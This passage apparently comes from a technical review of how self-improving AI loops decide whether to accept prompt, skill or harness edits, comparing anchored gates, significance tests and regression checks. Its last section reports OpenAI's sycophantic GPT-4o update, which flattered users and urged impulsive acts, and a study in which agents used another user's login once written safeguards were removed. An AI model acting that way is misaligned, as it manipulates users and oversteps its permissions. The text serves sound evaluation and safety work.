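The incumbent gate used the same tolerance as the start gate, so its losses came from the moving anchor. These losses became more common as the runs grew longer. In a separate set of runs, the researchers raised the margin enough to rule out errors in the average. None of the 608,743 accepted edits lowered the true average, but individual categories still fell by up to 0.50 with the incumbent anchor and up to 0.60 with no anchor. With the start anchor, every category stayed within the proven limit.

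The start anchor did not protect later gains in this way. Under strong conflict, at least one category fell more than 0.2 below its best level in up to 66% of runs with the start anchor, compared with at most 2% with the record anchor.

Many losses were temporary. With moderate conflict, up to 67% of runs using the greedy gate lost a category at some point, but at most 5% still had the loss at the end. Testing only the final version would have missed most of these losses, although in a product people would have used the damaged versions in between.

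### The anchor test with a language model

Hamm and Zhang then tested the gates on a real language model, Qwen3-4B, which solved the tasks and rewrote its own system prompt. The same prompt had to work for six kinds of problem: sums, products, greatest common divisors, least common multiples, counting animals' legs, and simple geometry. The starting prompt scored 0.39 on average. At each of 50 decisions, the model received some of its failures and proposed a new prompt.

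Each gate ran 15 times. The greedy gate reused one validation set of 200 items per category. The others drew 100 new items per category for every decision and required a margin of two standard errors, and those with a category check had a tolerance of 0.05. The researchers also scored every prompt that went into use on a separate test of 500 items per category:

| Gate | Gain in average | Accepted edits per run | Runs that lost a category | Still lost at the end |
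|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.44 | 9.7 | 7 of 15 | 0 |
| Margin only | 0.40 | 5.1 | 6 of 15 | 0 |
| Incumbent anchor | 0.34 | 4.1 | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Start anchor | 0.37 | 5.2 | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Record anchor | 0.34 | 3.6 | 0 of 15 | 0 |

Thirteen of the 30 runs without an anchor lost a category, compared with none of the 30 runs with a start or record anchor. In all 13, the average score was above its starting level when the loss first appeared. One run's average rose from 0.39 to 0.61 while its geometry score fell from 0.29 to 0.08. By the final prompt, every lost category had recovered to within 0.2 of its starting score.

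This is good evidence for checking each category, at least when categories conflict. The researchers chose tasks with a lot of conflict. In a sample of 100 proposals, 66 raised the average while lowering some category by more than 0.05. The experiment is much weaker evidence about which anchor to use, because the incumbent anchor also prevented every loss. In 7 of the 13 runs, the first accepted edit caused the loss, and at that point the incumbent was still the starting version.

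The runs were also too short for small losses to add up. With about four accepted edits and a tolerance of 0.05, losses could have reached the threshold of 0.2 only if the incumbent gate had permitted nearly the full 0.05 in the same category every time. The evidence that permitted losses accumulate therefore comes from the proof and the simulations, not from Hamm and Zhang's runs with a language model.

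### The price of an anchor

A stricter anchor rejects more improvements. For the same candidate and measured scores, passing the record gate implies passing the start gate, which in turn implies passing a gate with only the margin. Whole runs are harder to compare because the system goes through different versions under each gate. In the simulations with strong conflict, the start gate raised the average by 0.13 to 0.20 less than the greedy gate did. In two of the three problems, the start and record gates accepted only a few edits before progress nearly stopped. When categories conflicted little, the anchors reduced gains only slightly, but there was also little regression to prevent.

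Progress can stop even when a much better version exists. Suppose a system scores 0.80 in both categories, and reorganising its prompt takes two edits. The first edit changes the scores to 0.70 and 0.95, and the second to 0.85 and 0.95. With a tolerance of 0.05, a start gate rejects the first edit, so a proposer that builds only on accepted versions never reaches the second. If the proposer makes both edits before submitting a candidate, the candidate passes. Hamm and Zhang recommend putting effort into the proposer, because a candidate built from several promising edits has a better chance than a single edit.

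They advise developers to choose the anchor to suit each category. A margin is enough if only the average matters. Categories that act as requirements, such as refusing harmful requests, need the start anchor, and the record anchor suits gains that users have come to depend on.

Developers sometimes have good reason to lower an anchor, for instance when a product stops supporting an old file format. But each reset permits a further loss up to the full tolerance. A company that resets its anchor each year with a tolerance of 0.05 could lose 0.25 in five years, before counting measurement error.

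### Bio-creep in medical software

Researchers who study drug trials call this kind of decline bio-creep. A noninferiority trial tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. The permitted difference, usually called the noninferiority margin, corresponds to a tolerance in this report. If each trial compares a new drug with the one that passed most recently, the drugs can become gradually less effective even though every trial succeeds.

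*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) asked whether software could decline in the same way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had until then approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers release updates under a procedure agreed in advance, but did not specify a rule for accepting them. Software updates are quicker and cheaper to develop than new drugs, so small losses would have many more chances to add up.

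Feng and colleagues simulated software that classifies patients as ill or healthy. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if neither score was more than 0.05 below the reference version's and at least one was higher. The researchers compared six policies, running each 50 times in each simulation.

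In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered one score by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, and the two scores took turns. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten steps. The table gives the final sensitivity and specificity:

| Policy | Reference for a new version | Gradual decline | Rises and falls |
|---|---|---|---|
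| Fixed | None, keeps the first version | 0.788, 0.787 | 0.697, 0.697 |
| Blind | None, accepts everything | No better than guessing | 0.711, 0.712 |
| Reset | Latest approved version | 0.715, 0.719 | 0.801, 0.801 |
| Baseline | First version | 0.779, 0.778 | 0.749, 0.749 |
| BAC | Every approved version | 0.778, 0.781 | 0.799, 0.799 |
| BABR | Every approved version | 0.777, 0.782 | 0.799, 0.799 |

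Reset, which corresponds to the incumbent anchor, let both scores fall by about 0.07 in the first simulation, more than the tolerance for any one update. Baseline, which corresponds to the start anchor, prevented most of that decline, but in the second simulation it let the software lose much of what it had gained.

BAC and BABR did well in both. With exact scores, staying within 0.05 of every approved version is the same as staying within 0.05 of the best score so far, so these policies resemble the record anchor. They also limit statistical mistakes. BAC keeps the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window below a set value, while BABR permits more risk after the manufacturer has shown a real improvement.

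Testing candidates delayed improvements. When every proposal improved both scores by four percentage points, all four policies that tested candidates ended with scores of about 0.80. But sensitivity averaged over the whole period was 0.753 with BAC and 0.771 with Reset, compared with 0.790 when the policy accepted every proposal.

BAC also failed in a simulation where changing conditions kept altering which version was better. It ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for keeping the first version. Some updates had looked better on old data than they were by the time they went into use. A system whose users change their requests could have the same problem, so a developer should keep the old version itself as well as its scores, and retest it on current tasks. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy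 in between.

Congress gave the FDA's approach a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. In its guidance on devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The testing protocol includes acceptance criteria, so the FDA can review them before the first update.

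The law sets no numerical tolerance. But if the FDA cleared a device because it was substantially equivalent to an existing product, called the predicate, the updated device must remain substantially equivalent to that predicate. This makes the predicate something like a fixed anchor. How well it prevents bio-creep depends on the tests and limits in each plan.

### A cap on the average change

A criterion can also limit the total change across old tasks without checking each category. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule, called Two-Gate, for agents that edit their own harness. The rule divides tasks into those the current agent fails and those it solves. The first gate requires a minimum gain on the failed tasks. The second limits the average size of the change on the solved tasks, whether their scores go up or down.

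If L is the amount that the failed tasks add to the overall score, Z the share of tasks that the agent fails, and δ the limit on the average change, then with exact scores

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

The rule accepts an update only when the right-hand side is positive. It counts every permitted change on the solved tasks as a loss, which is the worst case. Each accepted update therefore improves the overall score, and Cai and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gains add up over a run.

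Losses in a single category can also add up, because the rule compares each candidate with the current agent. In the earlier example of ten edits, suppose half of all tasks belong to each category, and the agent solves any given task either always or never. Each edit fixes 7% of the tasks in category 2, so L is 0.035, and breaks 5% of those in category 1. Before the first edit, the agent solves 55% of all tasks. The edit breaks 4.5% of these, which is within the limit of δ = 0.05, and L exceeds the allowance for losses, 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.0275. Before the tenth edit, the agent solves 64% of all tasks, so the allowance has grown to 0.032, which is still less than L. The rule therefore accepts all ten edits, and the agent's success rate in category 1 falls from 0.90 to 0.40.

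The loss can also happen all at once. If one kind of task makes up 5% of the tasks the agent solves, a single update could break all of them and still meet the limit. Cai and colleagues also bound the total change in task scores over a run, but that bound grows with the number of accepted updates. They mention an extension that protects separate groups of tasks, which would need reliable measurements for each group.

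The worst-case allowance also limits when the rule can accept updates. When every task is simply right or wrong and δ is 0.05, it cannot accept any update once the agent solves more than about 95.2% of tasks, because fixing all the remaining failures would add less than the allowance. Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second rule, which subtracts the candidate's own measured losses instead of the full allowance. This rule can accept an update above that level if the update does little damage. It also stops counting improvements on solved tasks as losses.

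In an experiment on Python programming problems, Cai and colleagues generated 288 candidate changes using three methods and checked them on 48 validation tasks in each of four settings. The check used confidence bounds, so a candidate had to meet the targets even after allowing for measurement error. Two of the 288 passed. When the researchers ran the candidates repeatedly on other tasks, between 26% and 39% of those from each method appeared to meet the same targets. One rejected candidate had an estimated gain of 0.146 from failed tasks, above the required 0.05, but its lower confidence bound was only 0.038. The repeated runs on other tasks later supported that candidate's overall improvement of at least 0.056.

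## Accepting updates on noisy test scores

Cai and colleagues' check rejected at least one useful change because 48 validation tasks could not measure its benefit precisely enough. Such a check can also wrongly accept a harmful change that happened to score well. More test items make both mistakes rarer, but the model has to answer each one, usually both with and without the change.

### How large the errors are

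If a system solves half the problems in a category, its score on 100 of them has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05. Roughly one measurement in twenty will be off by 0.10 or more. A gate that tests the incumbent and the candidate on six categories relies on 12 measurements, and one bad measurement can lead to the wrong decision.

Hamm and Zhang calculate an error limit that covers all of these measurements together. With K categories, m versions and n new test items per category, there is at most a chance δ that any measured score is further than ε from the true score, where

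ε = √(ln(2Km/δ)/(2n))

For six categories, two versions and a 5% failure chance, this gives:

| Items per category | ε for one decision | ε for a run of 300 decisions | Answers needed per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 1,200 |
| 1,200 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 14,400 |
| 20,000 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 240,000 |

The run of 300 decisions has a larger error because the same 5% has to cover all of them. The increase is modest, since ε grows only with the square root of a logarithm. Halving the error, however, takes four times as many items.

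These errors weaken the protection that an anchor gives. With 100 items per category and a tolerance of 0.05, the start anchor limits a category's loss over 300 decisions to 0.05 + 2 × 0.24, or about 0.54. A category could fall from 0.60 to 0.06 and stay within that limit. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations with 100 items and a margin of two standard errors, the largest loss under this anchor was 0.25. The guaranteed limit is looser because it assumes the most variable scores possible and errors that are all in the unfavorable direction.

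The average is easier to measure because it pools all six categories. Even so, the error limit for a candidate's average gain is 0.18 over the same run. A margin above that limit guarantees, with 95% confidence, that every accepted update is a real improvement, but few updates raise the average that much. When Hamm and Zhang set the margin at 0.19, their simulated gates accepted one edit in 18,000 runs. With 20,000 items per category and moderate conflict between categories, the start gate achieved 86% of the gain it would have made with exact scores. That many answers are easy to simulate, but 300 decisions would require 72 million answers from a language model.

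### Counting fixed and broken items

A gate can reduce the noise by testing the old and new versions on the same items, so that neither gets an easier set. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to judge edits to an agent's skill document. Its rule counts the w items that the edit fixes and the ℓ items that it breaks, and ignores items that both versions get right or both get wrong.

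If the edit makes no difference overall, each changed item is equally likely to be a fix or a break, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is the probability that w + ℓ fair tosses would produce at least w fixes:

p = Pr[Binomial(w + ℓ, ½) ≥ w]

Eight fixes and no breaks give p = (½)⁸ = 0.004, which is strong evidence of an improvement. Five fixes and three breaks give p = 93/256 = 0.36, so an edit with no real benefit would do at least this well more than a third of the time. The net gain alone can be misleading. An edit that fixes 20 items and breaks 12 has the same net gain as one that fixes eight and breaks none, but the first has a p-value of 0.11 and the second 0.004.

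The probability has to include the observed count. The formula printed in the SAGE paper has ">" instead of "≥", which would give p = 0 for eight fixes and no breaks, even though chance alone could produce that result. This is probably a misprint, because Wang and colleagues also state that p is 1 when no items change, which is true only with "≥".

SAGE can treat each break as λ times as important as a fix. The test then replaces ½ with λ/(1 + λ), so with λ = 2 the p-value for eight fixes and no breaks rises to 0.039. To pass, an edit needs a p-value below a chosen level and more than λ fixes for every break. It must also break no more than a set share of the items the incumbent solves.

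Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with the greedy gate in SkillOpt, the skill-editing system described earlier. The same optimiser proposed edits for both gates, with equal numbers of proposals and equal token costs. They used four open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6) on five benchmarks. The ranges below cover the four models, and the last column is the average across them:

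| Benchmark | Solved items broken, greedy gate | Solved items broken, SAGE | Final score, SAGE minus greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro | 38.7–45.6% | 0% | +12.8 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 27.5–39.4% | 0% | +15.4 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 13.5–20.2% | 0% | +2.6 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 2.5–9.6% | 0–5.1% | +6.8 |
| SearchQA | 2.4–5.9% | 1.3–3.7% | +6.0 |

With DeepSeek-V4, the greedy gate accepted edits that broke 42.8% of the OfficeQA items the agent had already solved. The edits SAGE accepted broke a smaller share of solved items than the greedy gate's in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the same share in the other. Some of this improvement is by design, because SAGE's rule directly limits the share of solved items an edit may break.

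The final scores are more informative. SAGE had the highest score in all 20 combinations and beat the greedy gate by an average of 8.7 points. With DeepSeek-V4 on LiveMathematicianBench, for example, the score rose from 34.15 to 48.78. Wang and colleagues conclude that SAGE helps most where the greedy gate has the highest rate of breakage. This fits the top two rows of the table, but SpreadsheetBench had the third-highest rate and the smallest gain. Preventing regressions is therefore unlikely to explain all the improvement.

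### The winner's curse

Many loops generate several candidates at once and consider only the one with the highest score. Luck tends to inflate that score, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

Hu and Tang model the effect for a round with K candidates. Suppose that the candidates' true quality varies with a standard deviation of s, and the part of the measurement error that differs between them has a standard deviation of e. If both follow a bell curve, the best scorer's average lead over the mean candidate is

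measured lead = κ√(s² + e²)

where κ depends on K and is about 1.03 for four candidates. Only a share s²/(s² + e²) of this lead is real.

Suppose that s is 5 percentage points and e is 6, a plausible error with 16 test items. The highest-scoring of four rewrites will appear 8.0 points better than the average rewrite but will actually be 3.3 points better. With 256 items, e falls to 1.5 points. The measured lead then falls to 5.4 points and the real lead rises to 4.9, so using the larger test results in a better choice and a less inflated score.

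The bias gets worse when most candidates are harmful. Suppose a rewrite lowers true accuracy by 8 points and the standard error of its measured gain is also 8 points. It will still score higher than the incumbent about 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured gain will average 4.2 points.

Harmful candidates are common. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the incumbent. On a 16-item test, the best rewrite's real lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task.

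### Reusing the same test items

Testing on new items at every decision would prevent luck from carrying over, but most loops reuse the same selection set. Each later candidate builds on a version that did well on those items, so the scores drift away from true performance. This drift contributes to the gap of 13 to 20 points that Hu and Tang's pre-registered study found with 16 selection items.

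A loop can report steady progress without making any. Hu and Tang also started Qwen3.5-4B from instructions that were already good and tested it on two tasks: TREC, which involves classifying questions by the type of answer they need, and Banking77, which involves classifying messages from bank customers. With 16 selection items, the loops reported gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 points on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77.

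The validation scores of GEPA, the prompt optimiser, have the same problem. When GEPA started from its own best program and had 16 validation items, its validation scores rose by 25 points on each task. The real improvements were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. This does not undermine GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

A proposer that sees the selection items can make matters worse by writing advice for those items alone. Hamm and Zhang tested this with Qwen3-4B and a greedy gate over 100 decisions. The proposer saw examples of failures either from the selection set or from separate items, with 20 runs for each arrangement:

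| Selection items per category | Source of the failures | Real gain | Reported gain minus real gain | Final prompts with a lost category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Selection set | 0.378 | 0.068 | 3 of 20 |
| 10 | Separate items | 0.425 | 0.046 | 0 of 20 |
| 40 | Selection set | 0.406 | 0.008 | 3 of 20 |
| 40 | Separate items | 0.442 | 0.011 | 0 of 20 |

A lost category is again one whose score fell by more than 0.2 from its starting value. With ten items per category, the loop's measured gain was higher than its real gain even when the proposer had no access to those items, and the gap was larger when it did. With 40 items per category, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The lower real gains and lost categories may have another cause, because a proposer that learns from the selection set also has a much smaller variety of failures to learn from.

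Reusing a test set may also have a benefit. If an incumbent's high score is partly luck, later candidates will struggle to beat it unless they inherit the same luck. Hu and Tang call this lock-in and suggest that it makes a greedy gate more cautious. Their data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations with strong conflict, the true average fell by more than 0.02 at some point in 7% of greedy runs that reused a test set, compared with 99% of runs in which the gate drew new items for every decision and had no margin.

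A developer can also reuse a test set safely by hiding the scores from the proposer. If the proposer learns only whether the gate accepted each candidate, the results can influence it in a limited number of ways. Hamm and Zhang use this fact to derive an error limit for a set that serves T decisions and up to k acceptances:

ε = √([k ln(T + 1) + ln(2KmT/δ)]/(2n))

For six categories, 300 decisions and ten acceptances, a reused test set of about 13,800 items per category keeps ε at 0.05 with 95% confidence. Drawing new items for each decision would take about 2,400 per category each time, or about 713,000 per category over all 300 decisions. The guarantee fails if anyone gives the proposer the scores or the failed items.

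A smaller set of hidden items is enough to correct the loop's reported gain. Hu and Tang tested the starting and current instructions on 64 items not used for selection. This took 128 answers, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection items used to score its candidates. The test removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still too large to confirm a small improvement; confirming one would take a few hundred items.

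### Choosing a margin

A margin helps most when real improvements have become rare, because an increasing share of high scores then comes from luck. Hamm and Zhang tested this by starting from a strong prompt with an average score of 0.78. Their gates drew 50 new items per category at each of 100 decisions and had no check on individual categories. Each margin had ten runs:

| Margin | Gain | Accepted edits per run | Accepted edits with no real gain | Runs in which the average fell by more than 0.02 |
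|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.037 | 12.0 | 54 of 120 | 7 of 10 |
| 1 standard error | 0.034 | 3.9 | 9 of 39 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 standard errors | 0.013 | 1.2 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 10 |

The smaller margin prevented the falls without measurably reducing the gain, and with a third as many changes to the system. The larger margin lost most of the gain, and two of its runs accepted no changes. Hamm and Zhang designed the experiment to make such falls likely, so the 7 of 10 does not indicate a typical rate.

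The best margin also depends on the proposer. If candidates change true performance by μ on average, with a standard deviation of s, and independent measurement errors have a standard deviation of e, Hu and Tang show that the best margin for a single round is

τ = −μe²/s²

In a pilot with a small Qwen model on TREC, later rewrites had an average effect of −9.4 points, with a standard deviation of 7.1. With 16 items, the error is 7.9 points and the formula gives a margin of about 12 points. With 256 items, the error is about 2 points and the margin is 0.7 points. A greedy gate uses a margin of zero, which is right only if candidates have no effect on average. The formula applies to one round at a time, however, and doesn't account for how accepting an update affects later proposals.

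### Limiting mistakes over a whole run

A test with a 5% chance of error will give wrong results if a loop uses it often enough. Several methods address this, but they limit different kinds of error.

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a test that treats the comparison as a series of bets. The test starts with a stake of 1 and goes through the items one at a time. The stake grows by half when the candidate fixes an item and halves when the candidate breaks one. The test accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the expected stake never exceeds 1, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

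This remains true no matter how often the gate checks the stake, so the gate can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Eight fixes in a row are enough to accept an update, but a single break raises the number of fixes needed to ten. An ordinary paired test at the 5% level would accept an update with five fixes and no breaks, but the developer has to choose the number of items in advance.

Shawn tested PACE on school mathematics with 40 selection items and five runs per model. The starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement among many doubtful edits. Between 30% and 42% of the edits that a greedy gate accepted brought no gain on separate test items. PACE accepted only the real improvement in every run. When the harmful instruction was milder, PACE gained 14 points, compared with 18 for the greedy gate.

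PACE's guarantee covers one candidate at a time. If a proposer submits 100 candidates that are no better than the incumbent, a 5% error rate allows five acceptances on average. That limit holds only if the test items did not influence the choice of candidates to test. Hu and Tang point out that picking the best of several candidates on the same items, or reusing those items in later rounds, removes the guarantee. SAGE's guarantee also applies to one comparison at a time.

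TRUST, the method of Gao and colleagues, adjusts its tests across rounds to keep the expected share of accepted updates that are harmful below a chosen level. It counts an update as harmful only if the loss exceeds a permitted amount, so small losses can add up, as they do with an incumbent anchor. A language model helps set how strictly TRUST treats each candidate, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this model sometimes misjudges candidates.

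The strictest methods limit the chance of accepting even one harmful update in a run. Hamm and Zhang describe SGM as dividing a total error allowance among the rounds. If a developer split a 5% allowance equally among 100 decisions, each test would have to meet a significance level of 0.05%. With no breaks, a paired test would then require 11 fixes instead of the five needed at 5%.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) presents REUSE, which gives this kind of guarantee with a single reused test set. The proposer receives only the gate's decision to accept or reject its candidate. In the experiments, up to 20.7% of the updates accepted by competing methods were not real improvements, compared with none for REUSE.

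| Method | What it limits | What a 5% limit means |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | The chance of accepting each candidate that is no better | Up to 5 acceptances, on average, from 100 such candidates |
| TRUST | The expected share of accepted updates that are harmful | On average, at most 1 accepted update in 20 is harmful |
| SGM | The chance of accepting any harmful update in a run | At least 95% of runs accept none |
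| REUSE | The chance of accepting any update that is not a real gain, with a reused test set | In at least 95% of runs, every accepted update is a real gain |

All four guarantees concern an average score, so none of them replaces an anchor for each category.

### Do these tests improve the final system?

Rejecting more bad updates should lead to a better system, but a strict gate also rejects good ones. SAGE's results suggest that the system gains much more from rejecting bad updates than it loses from rejecting good ones. Hu and Tang found no such gain from the rules they tested.

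Their pre-registered study used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on TREC, Banking77 and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Every rule had eight runs in each of four combinations of model and task, and the final measure was held-out accuracy. They compared three rules with greedy acceptance:

- A paired test at the 5% level, which is SAGE's test with fixes and breaks weighted equally.
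- A rule called select-then-confirm, which chooses a candidate on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
- A rule that sets its threshold from a pilot run, using the typical quality of that proposer's candidates.

With 16 selection items, the pilot-based rule finished an average of 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (95% interval from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above). Select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below, a difference that could also be due to chance. The paired test did worst on TREC, where it finished 7.4 points behind with the smaller model and 12.3 behind with the larger one.

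The small test set explains much of the paired test's poor result. The smallest result that can pass is five fixes and no breaks, a gain of 31 percentage points on 16 items, so a candidate with a real gain of 10 points would usually fail. Rejecting such a candidate can lose much of the improvement available in these loops, because the first rewrite often brings most of it. PACE, which the pre-registered runs did not include, would need at least eight more fixes than breaks, which is half of the set.

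SAGE's experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | SAGE experiments | Pre-registered study |
|---|---|---|
| What the loop edits | Skill documents | Short instructions |
| Tasks | Advanced mathematics, spreadsheets, documents, search questions, household tasks | Classifying questions and bank messages, school mathematics |
| Selection items | Size not reported | 16, 64 or 256 |
| Repeated runs | None reported | 8 per rule in each setting |
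| Settings of the rules | Tuned on held-out data | Fixed before the runs |
| Measure | Final score | Gain in held-out accuracy |

Unlike any of the rules in the pre-registered study, SAGE also penalises breaks and limits the share of solved items that an edit may break. When Wang and colleagues tested a version with the item-by-item comparison but no significance test, it accounted for 6.2 of SAGE's 8.7-point advantage. Adding the significance test contributed the other 2.5. Most of SAGE's benefit therefore came from a component that Hu and Tang did not test, so the two sets of results do not directly contradict each other.

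The tuning may also have helped SAGE. One choice of settings makes SAGE identical to the greedy gate, so a developer who tunes SAGE can choose greedy acceptance whenever that works best. The greedy gate had no settings to tune. SAGE's lead in all 20 combinations is unlikely to be luck alone, but the size of the lead is uncertain without repeated runs.

The pre-registered study's combined comparison for the pilot-based rule had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 3.2 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. Hu and Tang did not study agents or programming tasks, where outcomes vary more between attempts.

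In most other experiments, too, statistical gates prevented bad updates without raising the final score. REUSE finished within 0.04 percentage points of the best competing methods. In Shawn's experiment, PACE and the greedy gate each gained 57 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a three-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and the greedy gate 54, but the greedy results varied so much that five runs are too few to establish a difference. In Hamm and Zhang's language-model runs, greedy acceptance gained 0.04 more than a gate with a margin, although greedy acceptance used a larger, reused test set.

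On this evidence, a significance test probably does little for a developer who wants only the highest final score, and it can do harm when there are very few items. The case for testing is stronger when every accepted version goes into use, because users then experience bad updates even if later ones repair them. A larger selection set can help with either goal. Increasing it from 16 to 256 items raised greedy acceptance's held-out gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one, but made no clear difference on GSM8K. GEPA also did not gain more with a larger set, because its smaller set allowed about ten times as much search.

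### A small comparison on Terminal-Bench

Wang and colleagues at RELAI, a different group from the one behind SAGE, argue that checks for regressions do improve the final system. Their method, RELAI-VCL, rejects any edit that improves performance on new tasks but worsens it on tasks the agent already solved. They compared it with GEPA and Meta Harness in the two-round experiment described earlier, which used command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. All the agents used GPT-5.5, and each method had 200 trial runs per round.

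The first round used 12 hard tasks, and the second added ten more. Each finished agent attempted every task twice. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of successful attempts:

| Agent | First 12 tasks, after round 1 (of 24) | All 22 tasks, after round 1 (of 44) | All 22 tasks, after round 2 (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 24 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 30 | 26 |
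| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 32 | 34 |

RELAI-VCL led at every stage, but its final lead over GEPA, 77.3% to 72.7%, was only two attempts. If all attempts were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about nine percentage points. Wang and colleagues also conclude that GEPA's first round made the agent worse on the larger set of tasks, but the agent succeeded on just one fewer attempt after that round than it had before optimisation. GEPA's prompt contained details copied from the first 12 tasks, which is better evidence than the one-attempt drop that the prompt was fitted to those tasks.

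The comparison does not isolate the effect of RELAI-VCL's ban on regressions, because RELAI-VCL could change prompts, tools, memory and code, while the version of GEPA in the table could change only prompts. One of RELAI-VCL's accepted edits made the agent run checks before declaring a task complete, which could improve its success rate regardless of the rule used to accept the edit. A fairer test would run RELAI-VCL with and without the ban. It would also be valuable for a group with no stake in RELAI-VCL to repeat the comparison.

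Banning every measured regression can block harmless updates because test scores are noisy. Suppose an agent solves each of 20 tasks 90% of the time. An exact copy would solve all 20 in a single round with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so a gate that required success on every task would reject it about 88% of the time. Repeating each task reduces these mistakes but leaves the optimiser fewer attempts for finding better edits.

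## What a passed regression test leaves unprotected

An acceptance criterion limits losses only in the categories that a developer measures, and only while the model, the correct answers and the grader stay the same. Each of these conditions can fail while every test still passes.

### Behaviour that no test measures

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came before the release:

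| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |
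| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels in use | Some testers found it slightly off |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. The scores were good, but a few testers were uneasy. The company relied on the scores and released the model, and later called that the wrong decision.

A stricter tolerance would not have helped, because the criterion did not include a sycophancy score. Testing the update's changes separately did not help either, because each looked beneficial alone. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

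A developer can turn every such failure into a new test, as OpenAI did when it added sycophancy to its release evaluations. OpenAI also decided that concerns about behaviour can block a launch even when the scores look good. These changes protect against a repeat, but the next failure may be one that nobody has thought to measure, so developers also need a quick way to restore the previous version. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and saw the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

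### Overlapping safeguards

A test can also cover the right behaviour and still miss a loss of protection. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied agents with several safeguards against the same harm. If one safeguard is enough to prevent the harm, deleting another changes almost nothing that a gate can measure.

Their main experiment used AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated applications. The agent's notes contained logins for several apps, and in some tasks the login noted for the app in question belonged to another user, although the task never required it. Four written safeguards discouraged the agent from using it:

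- a label on each note naming its owner
- an instruction to use a login only if it matched the user's own records
- an instruction to check the account after logging in
- a general warning to use only the user's own logins

A program detected misuse by checking for actions in the other user's account. So and colleagues measured the misuse rate for all 16 combinations of safeguards and called a combination protected if the rate was at most 5%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent, either of the first two safeguards alone was enough for protection. The starting harness therefore had a depth of two, meaning that at least two deletions were needed to leave it unprotected.

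Deletions that left the harness protected caused new misuse in 1.6% of trap tasks, compared with 42.2% for deletions that left it unprotected. A typical batch of 40 test tasks contained four traps, so a gate would detect one of these nearly harmless deletions about 6% of the time (1 − 0.984⁴).

So and colleagues then ran 411 improvement loops. In most of them, the proposer deleted one randomly chosen safeguard per round, for eight rounds. The table covers the AppWorld loops with DeepSeek, six for each gate. The last column gives the misuse rate when a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, used the final harnesses:

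| Gate | Loops that ended unprotected | Average final depth | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Greedy, and no new misuse in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy, and a 120-run misuse audit | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Greedy, and an audit with each safeguard removed in turn | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Paired significance test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

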